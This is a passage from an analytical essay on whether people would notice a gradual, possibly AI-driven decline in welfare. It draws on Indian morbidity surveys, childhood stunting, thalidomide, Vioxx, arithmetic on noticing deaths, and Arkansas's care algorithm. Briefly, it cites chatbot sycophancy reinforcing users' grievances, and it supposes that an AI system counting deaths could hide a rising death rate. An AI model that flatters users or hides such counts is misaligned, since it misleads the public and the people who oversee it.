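A chatbot can relieve loneliness more easily than any other feeling that might warn people of a decline, and grief is the next easiest. Its effect on resentment is less predictable. A chatbot that flatters its users will tend to agree with their complaints, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments this left people more certain that they were right. A tenant who complains to a chatbot about a landlord might therefore end up angrier.

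But the tenant might also feel that complaining to the chatbot was enough. The people next door may have the same landlord and the same leak, and the neighbours can't act together until they talk to each other. None of these studies measured whether talking to a chatbot makes people less likely to organise. Zhao and colleagues found that people met others in person more often while they had no access to AI, which makes it plausible, though the effect was small and the block lasted only two weeks.

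A drug can suppress appetite, but talk can only distract a hungry person for a while, and so could the cheap virtual worlds that Kulveit and colleagues imagine. In 1944 and 1945, researchers at the University of Minnesota kept 36 healthy volunteers on about half their usual food for six months. The men had warm beds and each other's company, and they knew when the experiment would end, but none of this took their minds off food. They lost about a quarter of their weight and dreamed about meals, and some began collecting cookbooks. They also became listless and withdrawn, and lost interest in the friends they were living with and in almost everything else except eating.

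## Kerala and Bihar: when sick people report little illness

The Minnesota volunteers knew what they were missing because they had eaten properly all their lives. Someone who has been underfed or unwell since childhood, among neighbours in the same condition, has no memory of anything better. Hunger and pain can warn people of a decline only if people recognise them as abnormal, and reports of illness from two Indian states, Kerala and Bihar, suggest that people often don't.

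Kerala, on India's south-western coast, has high literacy and good access to doctors. Bihar, in the north, has long been one of the country's poorest states. In 1993–97, life expectancy at birth was 73.2 years in Kerala and 59.4 in Bihar, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *State-wise Life Expectancy*. Yet Keralites report far more illness than Biharis. The economist Amartya Sen discussed this puzzle in *Health: perception versus observation* (2002). Comparing rates disease by disease, he found that Americans, who lived slightly longer than Keralites, reported even more illness.

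Most of the figures come from the National Sample Survey (NSS), in which households report whether anyone has had an ailment in the past 15 days. *Age-Specific Analysis of Reported Morbidity in Kerala, India* (Dilip, 2007) gives the results for 2004. The NSS's *Key Indicators of Social Consumption in India* gives those for 2017–18, and Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people* gives those for 2025.

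| Share of people reporting an ailment | Kerala | Bihar | All India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 25% | 5% | 9% |
| 2017–18 | 24.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 39.7% | 9.9% | 13.1% |

Between 2004 and 2025, Bihar's rate of reported illness halved and then roughly quadrupled, ending at twice its 2004 level. Actual illness is unlikely to have changed that much, even with a pandemic in between, so people's answers or the interviewers' methods probably changed too. Meanwhile, life expectancy in Bihar had risen to 69.3 years by 2019–23, according to the Deccan Herald, about ten years more than in the mid-1990s.

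### Why a sick person might not report it

The survey defines an ailment as any departure from a state of physical or mental well-being, so people's answers depend on what they think well-being is. A farmer who, like his brothers, has been short of breath for years may assume that this is normal at sixty. In Kerala, a nurse would probably have told him that he had a lung disease. Sen argued that schooling and decent medical care help people recognise treatable conditions that they would otherwise accept as natural.

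People also have less reason to call themselves ill if nobody will treat them. *Horizontal inequity in outpatient care use and untreated morbidity* suggests that poor Indians often don't consider themselves ill where care is expensive or hard to reach. In 2017–18 Kerala had 105 hospital admissions a year for every thousand people, compared with fewer than 15 in Bihar.

An older survey shows the same thing within a single community. In 1944, the year after a famine killed millions in Bengal, public health researchers questioned villagers in Singur, near Calcutta. Sen often cited their finding that 48.5% of widowers, but only 2.5% of widows, described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Widows in Bengal generally had less food and less access to doctors than men, so they were very unlikely to be healthier. Some may have been afraid to complain in front of relatives, but Sen thought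 many had learned to expect so little that they saw nothing to report.

In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) used a survey of older Indians that covered both general health and specific disabilities. Where a woman lived generally affected how she rated her health, even after Chen and Mahal accounted for her disabilities.

### How much of Kerala's illness is real

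Keralites are older on average than other Indians, and old people are ill more often. But age can't be the whole explanation. In 2025, 17% of Keralites aged 15 to 29 reported an ailment, compared with 4.5% of Indians that age, according to South First's *Kerala’s healthcare paradox* (2026).

Dilip argues that Keralites aren't simply quicker to mention a cold, because their reported ailments would then be shorter than other people's. In 2004, the median chronic ailment had lasted two years in Kerala but three months in Bihar. However, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, compared the average duration of sickness in surveys from 1973–74 and 2014 and found the longest spells in Bihar and other poor northern states. That is what one would expect if people there mention only serious illnesses. I would give neither result much weight until somebody explains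 why they differ.

Good medicine can also increase illness in a population by keeping sick people alive. A diabetic in Kerala who gets insulin may report diabetes for thirty years, while one in Bihar who dies young reports it for only a short time.

Medical tests avoid some of these problems. A government survey found that Kerala had the lowest rates of anaemia in India in every age group, as Bajeli-Datt (2026) reports in *Keralam outperforms rest of India on anaemia prevalence*. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's own reports with test results and found that people substantially under-reported both high blood pressure and lung disease. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, but lung disease often makes people breathless, and some of those who didn't report it had probably noticed their breathlessness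 without thinking of it as a disease.

### Poorer people often do report more illness

In national surveys, uneducated Indians have reported more illness than educated ones, the opposite of what we would expect if low expectations hid illness everywhere. *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) compared the two groups using three such surveys. People with no education had about two and a half times the odds of reporting a recent sickness compared with people educated beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues got a similar result from the 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people.

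The results look different when researchers group people by spending. In 2017–18, 4.7% of the poorest fifth of rural Indians reported an ailment, compared with 6.8% of all rural Indians. This may be partly because of where poor people live. Suppose that 6% of the poor and 4% of the better-off report an illness in one state, while 28% of the poor and 22% of the better-off do in another. The poor report more illness in both states. But if nine-tenths of the poor live in the first state and seven-tenths of the better-off live in the second, then across both states 8% of the poor and 17% of the better-off report an illness.

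This would also mean that Sen and Subramanian's team could both be right. People in the same district share clinics, schools and ideas about health, so the sicker ones report more illness than their neighbours. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a review which found that people's ratings of their own health usually helped to predict who would die. Such ratings are good for identifying the sick person in a village but much worse for finding out that the whole village is sick, which is what people would need to know if a gradual decline affected everyone.

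### Rating an imaginary person

Researchers have tried to separate differences in health from differences in standards by using anchoring vignettes. Each vignette briefly describes a fictional person, whose health every respondent rates. Suppose a woman in Kerala says she has moderate difficulty walking, and a woman in Bihar says she has none. An interviewer then tells both of them about Anita, who can walk 200 metres before her knees hurt. If the woman from Kerala says Anita has moderate difficulty and the woman from Bihar says Anita has none, they are using different standards and may find walking equally difficult. If they give Anita the same rating, the woman from Bihar probably does walk more easily.

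In a large survey, statisticians treat each person's health as a hidden point on a scale. The possible answers, from "none" to "extreme", divide the scale into ranges, and people differ in where they put the boundaries. Because Anita's health is at the same point whoever rates her, differences in people's ratings of her show where they put the boundaries.

The method can reverse a survey's result. Gary King and colleagues, who introduced it in 2004, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently ended one party's 71 years in power. But about 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence lower than that of a fictional man who has no clean water, can't vote and suffers in silence. When the researchers adjusted for how people rated the fictional man,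 the Chinese respondents had less say than the Mexicans.

The corrections have been smaller for health. *Does reporting heterogeneity bias the measurement of health disparities?* used vignettes in Indonesia, India and China and found that social groups applied different standards, but correcting for this only modestly changed the estimated health gaps between them.

Vignettes work only if people judge their own health as they judge Anita's and if everyone imagines her the same way. They also can't detect a symptom that someone has stopped noticing, because the interviewer describes Anita's pain to the respondent. A woman might agree at once that Anita needs a doctor without thinking of the pain in her own knees.

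### Stunted children who don't feel hungry

Long-term undernutrition can be hard to recognise, even though hunger seems less open to interpretation than ill health. A child counts as stunted if their height is more than two standard deviations below the median for healthy children of the same age and sex. About 2% of well-nourished children are that short. In India's 2019–21 family health survey, 43% of children under five in Bihar and 23% in Kerala were stunted.

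A parent in Bihar who compares a stunted child with the neighbours' children will often see nothing wrong. Mercedes de Onis and Francesco Branca of the World Health Organization noted in 2016 that communities where most people are short often fail to recognise stunting.

The child may not complain either. Someone who fills up on rice every day can still lack protein, zinc and other nutrients, and a child who grows slowly needs less food. Repeated infections also stunt children who have enough to eat. Angus Deaton and Jean Drèze found that the share of rural Indians in households reporting that they lacked two square meals a day fell from about 17% in 1983 to 2.5% in 2004–05. Yet around the end of that period, nearly half of India's young children were stunted. Average calorie intake had also fallen, although they thought this might be because people were doing less heavy labour and had fewer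 infections.

This is a serious problem for treating hunger as a hard-floor outcome, because people may need a measuring tape and a growth chart to discover years of poor nutrition. In a trial in Zambia, published in 2017, Günther Fink and colleagues put full-size height charts on the walls of families' homes. The charts made no clear difference to children's growth overall, but children who were already stunted grew better. This subgroup result needs to be replicated, but it is what we would expect if some parents had the means to help and hadn't known that anything was wrong.

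### How quickly unusual weather comes to seem normal

Kerala and Bihar show that people's standards differ from place to place. In a gradual decline, how fast standards change over time would matter. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) estimated this for the weather from 2.18 billion Twitter posts by Americans between 2014 and 2016.

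The researchers counted posts about the weather in each county and week, and compared places where temperatures had changed by different amounts since the 1980s. People posted more when it was unusually cold in an already cold season, or unusually hot in a hot and humid one. But after about five years of similar temperatures, people stopped finding them worth mentioning. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

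Moore and colleagues also measured how positive or negative people's language was in posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made it more negative, and this effect was still there after five to ten years, so the weather was still making people unhappy even though they had stopped talking about it.

If greenhouse gas emissions stay high, this habit would make a very large change hard to notice. In the projections by Moore and colleagues, American temperatures rise steeply throughout the century, but any given year seems only slightly warmer than normal, and about a quarter of years seem cooler.

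A similar habit with food could hide a lot of hunger. Suppose a community's diet shrinks each year by 1% of its original size, and people treat what they ate four years earlier as normal. After thirty years they eat 30% less than at the start, but only about 5% less than what they consider normal.

Nobody has shown that people get used to eating less as quickly as they get used to changed weather, and I doubt that they do. A 30% cut in food would leave most adults losing weight and thinking about meals, whatever their neighbours ate. Moore and colleagues also warn that their result covers average temperatures, and that people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and fires, which sudden hunger resembles more closely. The result applies better to gradual losses, such as worse teeth, more tiredness, shorter children or a few more deaths each winter.

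Bihar is also an imperfect comparison because most Biharis in these surveys had not gone from good health care to bad. People in a rich country whose health began to decline because of AI would remember better health and could check medical records and old photographs. Their children would have only the records, and would need a reason to look at them. Contact with better-off people can also maintain a standard for comparison, as it did for the Omani rebels who could see how their Gulf neighbours lived.

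### Losses that people don't get used to

People do adapt surprisingly well to some bodily losses. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 patients on regular dialysis for kidney failure and to 49 healthy people, and asked them about their mood several times a day for a week. The patients were in about as good a mood as the healthy people. Healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much less happy than the patients were.

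Disability is often harder to get used to. In a 2008 study of British people who became disabled, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated that life satisfaction recovered about half of its initial drop after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one.

Severe chronic pain is among the hardest losses to adapt to. People stop noticing a constant smell within minutes, but lasting pain can make the nervous system more sensitive, so that even a light touch hurts. This supports the reply about starvation, because it means a society can't simply get used to agony. But a labourer whose back hurts every day, and who works beside others with bad backs, can keep suffering just as much while believing that pain is part of the job.

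## Vioxx and thalidomide: which drug deaths and injuries people could see

From 1999 to 2004, millions of people took the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, for aching backs and joints. It also made heart attacks more likely. Patients who had heart attacks could feel that something was badly wrong, but hardly any could trace the attack to the tablets. About forty years earlier, a few doctors had traced malformations in babies to the sedative thalidomide by questioning a few dozen mothers. Thalidomide probably injured far fewer people than Vioxx, but its harm was easier to catch because most doctors had never seen the malformation it caused, whereas heart attacks are common.

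### A malformation that doctors had hardly ever seen

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German drug company, began selling thalidomide without a prescription in 1957 and advertised it as safer than other sedatives. Many women took it early in pregnancy, when it can stop a baby's limbs from forming. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children between 1957 and 1962.

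Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that half of the affected children had damage only to their arms, about a quarter had damage to both arms and legs, and one in six had no ears. The drug did this harm between the 27th and 40th day after conception, when some women don't yet know they are pregnant. In Hamburg, about one in 590 newborns had these defects, and other malformations had not become more common.

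Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, told reporters in August 1962 that about one baby in 50,000 had been born with such deformities before thalidomide appeared, according to Papers Past's *Every 200th German Baby “Deformed By…”*. The same story put the 1961 rate for all of Germany at one in 200, which is hard to believe. West Germany had about a million births that year, so one in 200 would mean 5,000 affected babies, roughly the country's total for the whole time the drug was on sale.

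Even at Hamburg's lower rate, the malformation had become about 85 times as common. A maternity hospital with 2,000 births a year would previously have had one case every 25 years, but now had three or four a year. At the old rate, the chance of two or more cases in one year was about 1 in 1,300, so a doctor who saw two in a year could tell without statistics that something had changed.

It still took four years to identify thalidomide as the cause. A midwife who delivered 100 babies a year would have seen one case in about six years, and the family would probably have seen it as a private misfortune. Two German doctors described the new type of malformation in 1960, but people in many places didn't notice that it was becoming more common until 1961. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* lists poor communication between scientists and clinicians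 as one of the things that made the disaster worse.

Lenz got around this problem by visiting families. He and Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of an affected child, talked to as many parents as they could (*Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, Scientific American). Of 46 mothers whose babies had the typical limb defects, 41 had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy. Lenz presented this finding at a conference in Düsseldorf on 18 November 1961. A newspaper reported the suspicion the following week, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug before the end of the month.

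Forty-one out of 46 wasn't conclusive, because thalidomide was very popular and Lenz hadn't yet compared these women with mothers of healthy babies. Other researchers made that comparison in 1962, according to a University of Pittsburgh lecture on the case. Differences between neighboring countries also helped identify the cause. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany had none, while Canada had over 150 and the United States almost none, according to Sydney University Press's description of a book on the disaster. Some people had blamed fallout from nuclear tests, but fallout would have spread across these borders.

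The United States escaped largely because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide without more evidence of safety. Kelsey had read a letter in a British medical journal from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed numb, tingling feet after taking the drug for a long time. This supports the idea that people can rely on what they feel, because adults felt the nerve damage, one doctor connected it with the drug, and the warning protected babies from an injury that nobody yet knew about.

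Thalidomide also killed many embryos, but families and doctors noticed very little of this harm. Estimates of the number of miscarriages vary widely, and the true number is unknown, according to *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*. About one in seven recognised pregnancies ends in miscarriage anyway. A woman who miscarried after taking thalidomide grieved like any other, but neither she nor her doctor had reason to suspect the tablets. The miscarriages and the malformations involved the same company, drug and doctors, so comparing them gives better evidence than any comparison with Vioxx that an injury's rarity affects whether people notice the cause.

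The dispute over Duogynon, a hormonal pregnancy test sold in West Germany, was similar. Parents suspected it of causing birth defects, and they had just learned from thalidomide that a drug could do this. But the kinds of defects they reported also occur without any drug, and researchers were still arguing about the test decades later.

### What two trials of Vioxx found

Common painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can lead to stomach ulcers. Merck designed Vioxx to block mainly COX-2, to reduce the risk of ulcers. But blocking COX-2 can also raise blood pressure and reduce a substance that helps to prevent clots.

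In Merck's VIGOR trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or a high dose of Vioxx. According to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the two drugs worked about equally well, and patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen. But 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients.

Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so a fivefold difference could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks, that naproxen prevented them, or some of each. Merck favoured the second explanation. Aspirin prevents some heart attacks, so naproxen might too, but it would have had to prevent about four in five to account for the whole difference. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, later combined 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen prevented about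 one in seven.

They also combined the randomised trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and people on Vioxx had about 2.3 times the risk of the other patients. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Vioxx should have come off the market several years earlier. Other researchers who had pooled trials earlier had found no significant difference, so the evidence looked less clear at the time than it does in hindsight.

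Doctors were also reading an incomplete account of VIGOR. In December 2005 the editors of the journal that had published the VIGOR article warned in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that it had left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients. The trial's researchers replied that these had happened after the agreed cut-off date.

The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 2,586 people in 29 countries took either a standard 25 mg dose or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a clot, compared with 26 on placebo. There were 21 heart attacks in the Vioxx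 group and 9 in the placebo group. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, complained that researchers had discovered Vioxx's danger "only by happenstance" in a trial about bowel growths. That is only partly right, because Bresalier and colleagues had planned from the beginning to monitor heart problems. But the trial might not have taken place if Merck hadn't hoped to sell Vioxx for a new purpose.

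Ten people died in each group, so the death counts alone did not show that the drug was harmful. But the trial was too small to rule out a serious increase in deaths. A few patients got some warning. Seven people on Vioxx stopped treatment because of swelling in their limbs, compared with one on placebo, and 25 stopped because of high blood pressure, compared with seven on placebo. Patients could feel the swelling, but probably not the high blood pressure.

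### Why families and doctors couldn't see it

Suppose a 67-year-old man with arthritis dies of a heart attack after a year on Vioxx. If the drug doubles the risk, about half of the heart attacks among people like him who take it would have happened anyway, and no test or symptom shows whether his was one of them. His widow can't work it out by thinking back over his last months. She will probably blame his age, his smoking or his father's bad heart, which are all reasonable explanations.

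His doctor would not find it much easier to tell. About 10 in every thousand patients like these have a heart attack each year, so a doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would expect one heart attack a year without the drug and two with it. Two could easily happen by chance. The doctor would need about four years of such records to distinguish a doubling from chance, and about 16 years to detect a 50% increase.

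David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, looked for the pattern in the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health provider with more than 6 million members in California. He and his colleagues followed 1.4 million people who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers (*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005). They found 8,143 who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, and compared each with up to four similar people who hadn't. The odds of having a heart attack or dying suddenly of heart disease were about 1.6 times as high for people on Vioxx as for people on celecoxib, a rival drug. At high doses of Vioxx they were about 3.6 times as high, but only ten of the 8,143 patients were taking a high dose, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 10.

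Lenz had needed 46 mothers.

Graham and colleagues estimated the national damage by applying the increases in risk from VIGOR and APPROVe to 107 million American prescriptions and the normal rate of heart attacks in similar patients. They arrived at 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told a Senate committee that 30–40% of these people had probably died. The Kaiser records alone had suggested nearly 28,000 extra cases, a fifth of the highest estimate, but Graham called that figure extremely conservative. Researchers can name many of the children whom thalidomide injured, but for Vioxx they have only a range of estimates and can almost never say with confidence that the drug was to blame in a particular patient.

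The FDA office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about its dangers, which by Graham's account gave the agency a reason not to see them. Graham testified that superiors pressed for softer conclusions, and that one manager called the Kaiser study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. His account is one side of an angry dispute, but VIGOR's results had been public for almost four years by the time of the withdrawal.

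### How long one person would need to notice extra deaths

Drug injuries raise the wider question of how many extra deaths a population can suffer before an ordinary person notices them among people they know. Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer.

First we need to know how many people someone knows. Nobody can list them all, so *How Many People Do You Know?* (McCormick, Salganik and Zheng, 2010) used surveys in which 1,370 Americans said how many people they knew with each of 12 first names. If someone knows three of the 3 million people with a certain name, they know about a millionth of them, and so perhaps a millionth of all 300 million Americans, or 300 people. The researchers corrected for people's tendency to know others their own age and to forget some of those with common names. Respondents knew an estimated 611 people on average, and half knew fewer than 472. An acquaintance had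 to be someone the respondent could reach and had been in touch with in the past two years.

Take a woman who knows N = 600 people, and assume that a fraction m = 0.9% of them die in an ordinary year. She can expect λ = N × m = 5.4 deaths a year. Over T years she expects λT deaths, but the actual number will typically differ from this by about the square root of λT. If the death rate rises by a fraction r, she will see about rλT extra deaths. She can begin to distinguish the rise from chance when the extra deaths reach z times the typical fluctuation:

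rλT = z√(λT), and therefore T = z²/(λr²)

Scientists commonly use z = 2, which means that only about 2% of people would see so large an excess if nothing had changed. The table shows the waiting time for this woman, for someone with 240 acquaintances, and for 100 people who each know 600 different people and combine what they know. The figure of 240 is close to the average of 239 found in a recent survey in Ukraine, *Size estimation of key populations and ‘bridge populations’*.

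| Rise in the death rate | One person who knows 600 | One person who knows 240 | 100 people pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7,400 years | 18,500 years | 74 years |
| 10% | 74 years | 185 years | 9 months |
| 50% | 3 years | 7 years | 11 days |
| 100% | 9 months | 22 months | 3 days |

A rise in deaths that is half as large takes four times as long to notice, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the rise. A statistical office that records 3 million deaths a year could detect a 1% rise in about five days if random fluctuation were the only difficulty.

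Most of the simplifications make the woman's task look easier than it is. She knows the normal death rate exactly, but a real person would have to estimate it from earlier years, which would roughly double the wait. She also hears of every death. McCormick and colleagues point out that people often don't know important facts about their acquaintances, such as whether one has recently given birth. Hearing of only half the deaths would double the wait again. Even after waiting that long, about half of the people in her position would have seen fewer extra deaths than the formula requires. The shortest times in the table are the least reliable, because the square-root rule works poorly for a handful of deaths.

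If she settled for weaker evidence, with z = 1, she would notice a 10% rise in about 18 years instead of 74, but one person in six using that threshold would sound the alarm when nothing was wrong. Graham made a similar complaint about the FDA, which by his account treated a drug as safe until the evidence of danger was 95% certain. He compared this with refusing to carry an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. The comparison is loose, because a statistical test doesn't give the probability that a drug is dangerous. But he was right that someone has to choose between raising more false alarms and detecting real dangers later.

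If Vioxx caused 50,000 deaths in the United States over a little more than five years, near the upper end of Graham's estimates, it killed about 9,400 people a year. In a country of 290 million people with a death rate of 0.9%, that raises total deaths by roughly 0.36%. By the formula, a woman with 600 acquaintances would need about 57,000 years to notice the increase in deaths among them.

Even counting the victims who survived, there were 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the whole country, so the average American would have known 0.2 to 0.3 of these people. At least three Americans in four would have known none of them.

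### What makes extra deaths easier to notice

Graham asked the senators to imagine two to four airliners falling from the sky every week for five years. The number of victims would be the same, but everyone would notice, because a plane crash kills many people in one place on one day and the wreckage makes the cause obvious. Graham also calculated that 100,000 of these heart attacks and sudden deaths would have struck 27% of Wyoming's adults if they had all happened in that state.

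People notice even a small disaster if it happens in one town. Suppose something kills an extra 100 people a year in a town of 10,000, where 90 would normally die. A resident whose 600 acquaintances all live there would notice in about seven months. If the same 100 deaths were scattered across a country of 60 million, the formula gives a wait of more than 20 million years. A shared workplace or trade can have the same effect, because its members know one another and know what they have all been exposed to.

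However, when deaths are concentrated in some social groups, everyone else is less likely to notice them. Survey respondents were asked how many men they knew in prison. The average answer was 1.0, but the variance, a measure of how widely the answers differed, was 8.0. It would have been about 1 if everyone had been equally likely to know a prisoner. So a few people knew many prisoners and most knew none. Deaths concentrated in the same way could devastate some neighbourhoods while people a few miles away honestly reported that nothing had changed.

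Extra deaths are easier to notice when their cause is unusual, because she would see few similar deaths anyway. If she sees e extra deaths a year on top of λ similar ones, the wait is T = z²λ/e², so for a given number of extra deaths it grows in proportion to λ. A 10% rise means e = 0.54. If these deaths look like any others, she has to detect them among 5.4 ordinary deaths a year, which takes 74 years. If they all come from a disease that normally causes 1% of deaths, she would see two deaths from it within about three and a half years, and two would already be suspicious. But some of the injuries thalidomide caused also occur in other conditions, so even a drug known for distinctive injuries left some cases in doubt.

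Deaths of young people stand out in much the same way. If 100 of her acquaintances are under 25 and 0.05% of people that age die each year, she can expect one such death every 20 years. The heart patients in the Kaiser study were 67 on average, and people are sad but not surprised when someone that age dies of a heart attack.

Pooling is the most promising of these because people can choose to do it. In the table, 100 people with separate circles could notice in nine months what would take one person 74 years. Neighbours share many acquaintances, so they would gain less. Researchers have turned the idea into a survey method, which *The Network Survival Method for Estimating Adult Mortality* tested in Rwanda. They ask people about deaths in their personal networks, estimate the size of those networks, and calculate the death rate without official death records. Once people pool what they know,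 though, they are compiling statistics, and anyone who didn't take part has to trust their figures.

Statisticians can also struggle to spot a rise in deaths, because the number varies anyway. More people usually die in winter than in summer, and a bad flu season can kill tens of thousands more people than a mild one. If total deaths vary by 2% from year to year for such reasons, a 1% rise would take about 16 years to stand out in the annual totals, rather than five days. Separating deaths by age and cause can shorten this, but somebody has to think of looking, as the late discovery of rising midlife deaths in the United States showed. Even a perfect national total would have shown only that more people were dying. To link the deaths to Vioxx, researchers needed records of who had taken the drug and who hadn't.

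### When the death rate rises slowly

A gradual rise in the death rate would be harder to notice than a sudden rise of the same size. If the rate rose each year by 1% of its original level, a woman who kept a perfect record of deaths among her 600 acquaintances could distinguish the rise from chance after about 31 years, when the rate would already be 31% higher.

In practice she probably wouldn't notice even then, because she and her friends would have grown older. An adult's chance of dying in a given year roughly doubles every eight years. If she starts at 40 and most of the people she knows are about her age, deaths among them will be about 15 times as common by the time she is 71. She would expect to go to more funerals, and she couldn't feel that a quarter of the deaths were due to something new.

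People therefore learn of a slow rise in deaths from common causes only through counts. In Christiano's 2021 story, people felt safe because no one seemed to be dying. They might notice a strange new disease in their own town, but not a few more strokes and heart attacks each year. An AI system that recorded deaths and assigned their causes could hide such a rise without deceiving anyone about a death they had witnessed.

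A false count of deaths can be hard to maintain. Life insurers and pension funds record deaths because each death costs or saves them money, and undertakers and churches keep records too. If the record keepers don't answer to the same authority, someone can compare their records with the official total. The comparison might reveal missing deaths, but it wouldn't have identified Vioxx as a cause, because undertakers don't know which painkillers people took.

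## Automated benefit decisions in Arkansas and Australia

People whose benefits are cut usually hear about it from an official or a letter, so they at least know which organisation to blame, whereas a heart attack comes with no explanation of its cause. Even so, disabled people in Arkansas needed a federal trial in 2016 to find out why the state had reduced their help at home. In Australia, the government used a faulty calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people under a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme continued for nearly three years after critics had publicly explained the fault.

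### How Arkansas calculated hours of care

In Arkansas, Medicaid pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat, so they can stay out of nursing homes. For about 17 years nurses used their judgement to decide how many hours each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). State officials thought this left too much room for favouritism. In January 2016 they began using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*.

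A nurse still came to the house, but now typed the answers to 286 questions into a computer, according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021). Only about 60 of the answers affected the hours of care. The software worked through them like a flowchart to place each person in one of a fixed set of groups, and everyone in a group got the same allowance. The nurse could not add an hour for someone who plainly needed it.

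Small differences in the answers could have large effects. Some people lost dozens of hours of care a month because they scored a three instead of a four on a handful of questions. A fever in the three days before the visit could change someone's care for the whole year. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, noticed that catching pneumonia could apparently reduce a person's hours. A flowchart can do this if a new answer moves someone to a branch where their other needs no longer count. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the formula, denied that it had this effect.

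### Tammy Dobbs's day

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and can't use her hands. Until 2016 she received 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. An aide arrived at eight in the morning to get her out of bed, take her to the bathroom and make breakfast, and came back at lunchtime and in the evening. After the aide put her to bed, Dobbs stayed in the same position for 11 hours.

In 2016, an assessor typed in Dobbs's answers and told her she would get 32 hours of help a week, about four and a half a day instead of eight. Dobbs protested that she couldn't manage. "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me," the assessor replied, by Dobbs's account in the Guardian. Afterwards she had to train herself to need the toilet only when someone would be there to help. She put off baths, and had to choose between going to church and having a clean house.

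She knew immediately that she was worse off, and that her health hadn't improved, because cerebral palsy doesn't go away. De Liban made the same point about other clients in an interview on WMUK (2025), describing conditions such as quadriplegia and advanced multiple sclerosis as "things that don't get better". If someone's needs are the same and their hours have fallen by 40%, the change must be in the assessment. The Vioxx patients couldn't reason this way, because there were plausible innocent explanations for what happened to them.

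But Dobbs didn't know that a formula had set her hours, which answers had counted against her, or whether the formula was working as its designer intended. The assessors didn't know either. Nurses told people, "It's not me; it's the computer," according to De Liban.

De Liban heard from others who suffered more, including people who lay in their own waste, skipped meals or developed bedsores because nobody came to turn them. Washington, DC, introduced a similar system in 2018, and the lawyer Tina Smith Nelson told the Guardian that some clients there had died after losing care.

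People like Dobbs were unlikely to find one another. The formula cut hours for nearly half the people on the programme, according to Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the fight for care*, which would be roughly 4,000 people in a state of 3 million. An Arkansan with 600 acquaintances would on average have known fewer than one of them, and many of them seldom left home. De Liban could see the pattern because those affected all called the same office. He first heard about the cuts from Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy whose mother had given up her job to look after him. Complaints then came from all over the state.

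### What the lawyers found

In 2016 Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of Ledgerwood and an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. The lawyers then knew only that some kind of computer system was involved. In July the federal court refused to suspend the assessments while it heard the case (order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016). Over the next few months the lawyers questioned witnesses under oath and studied how the formula worked.

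At the trial, in the last week of October, De Liban asked Fries, who had come to explain the formula, whether he could work out a person's correct group from their assessment himself. Fries tried it with Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the judge that the software had been using the wrong calculation and that Jacobs would get her hours back.

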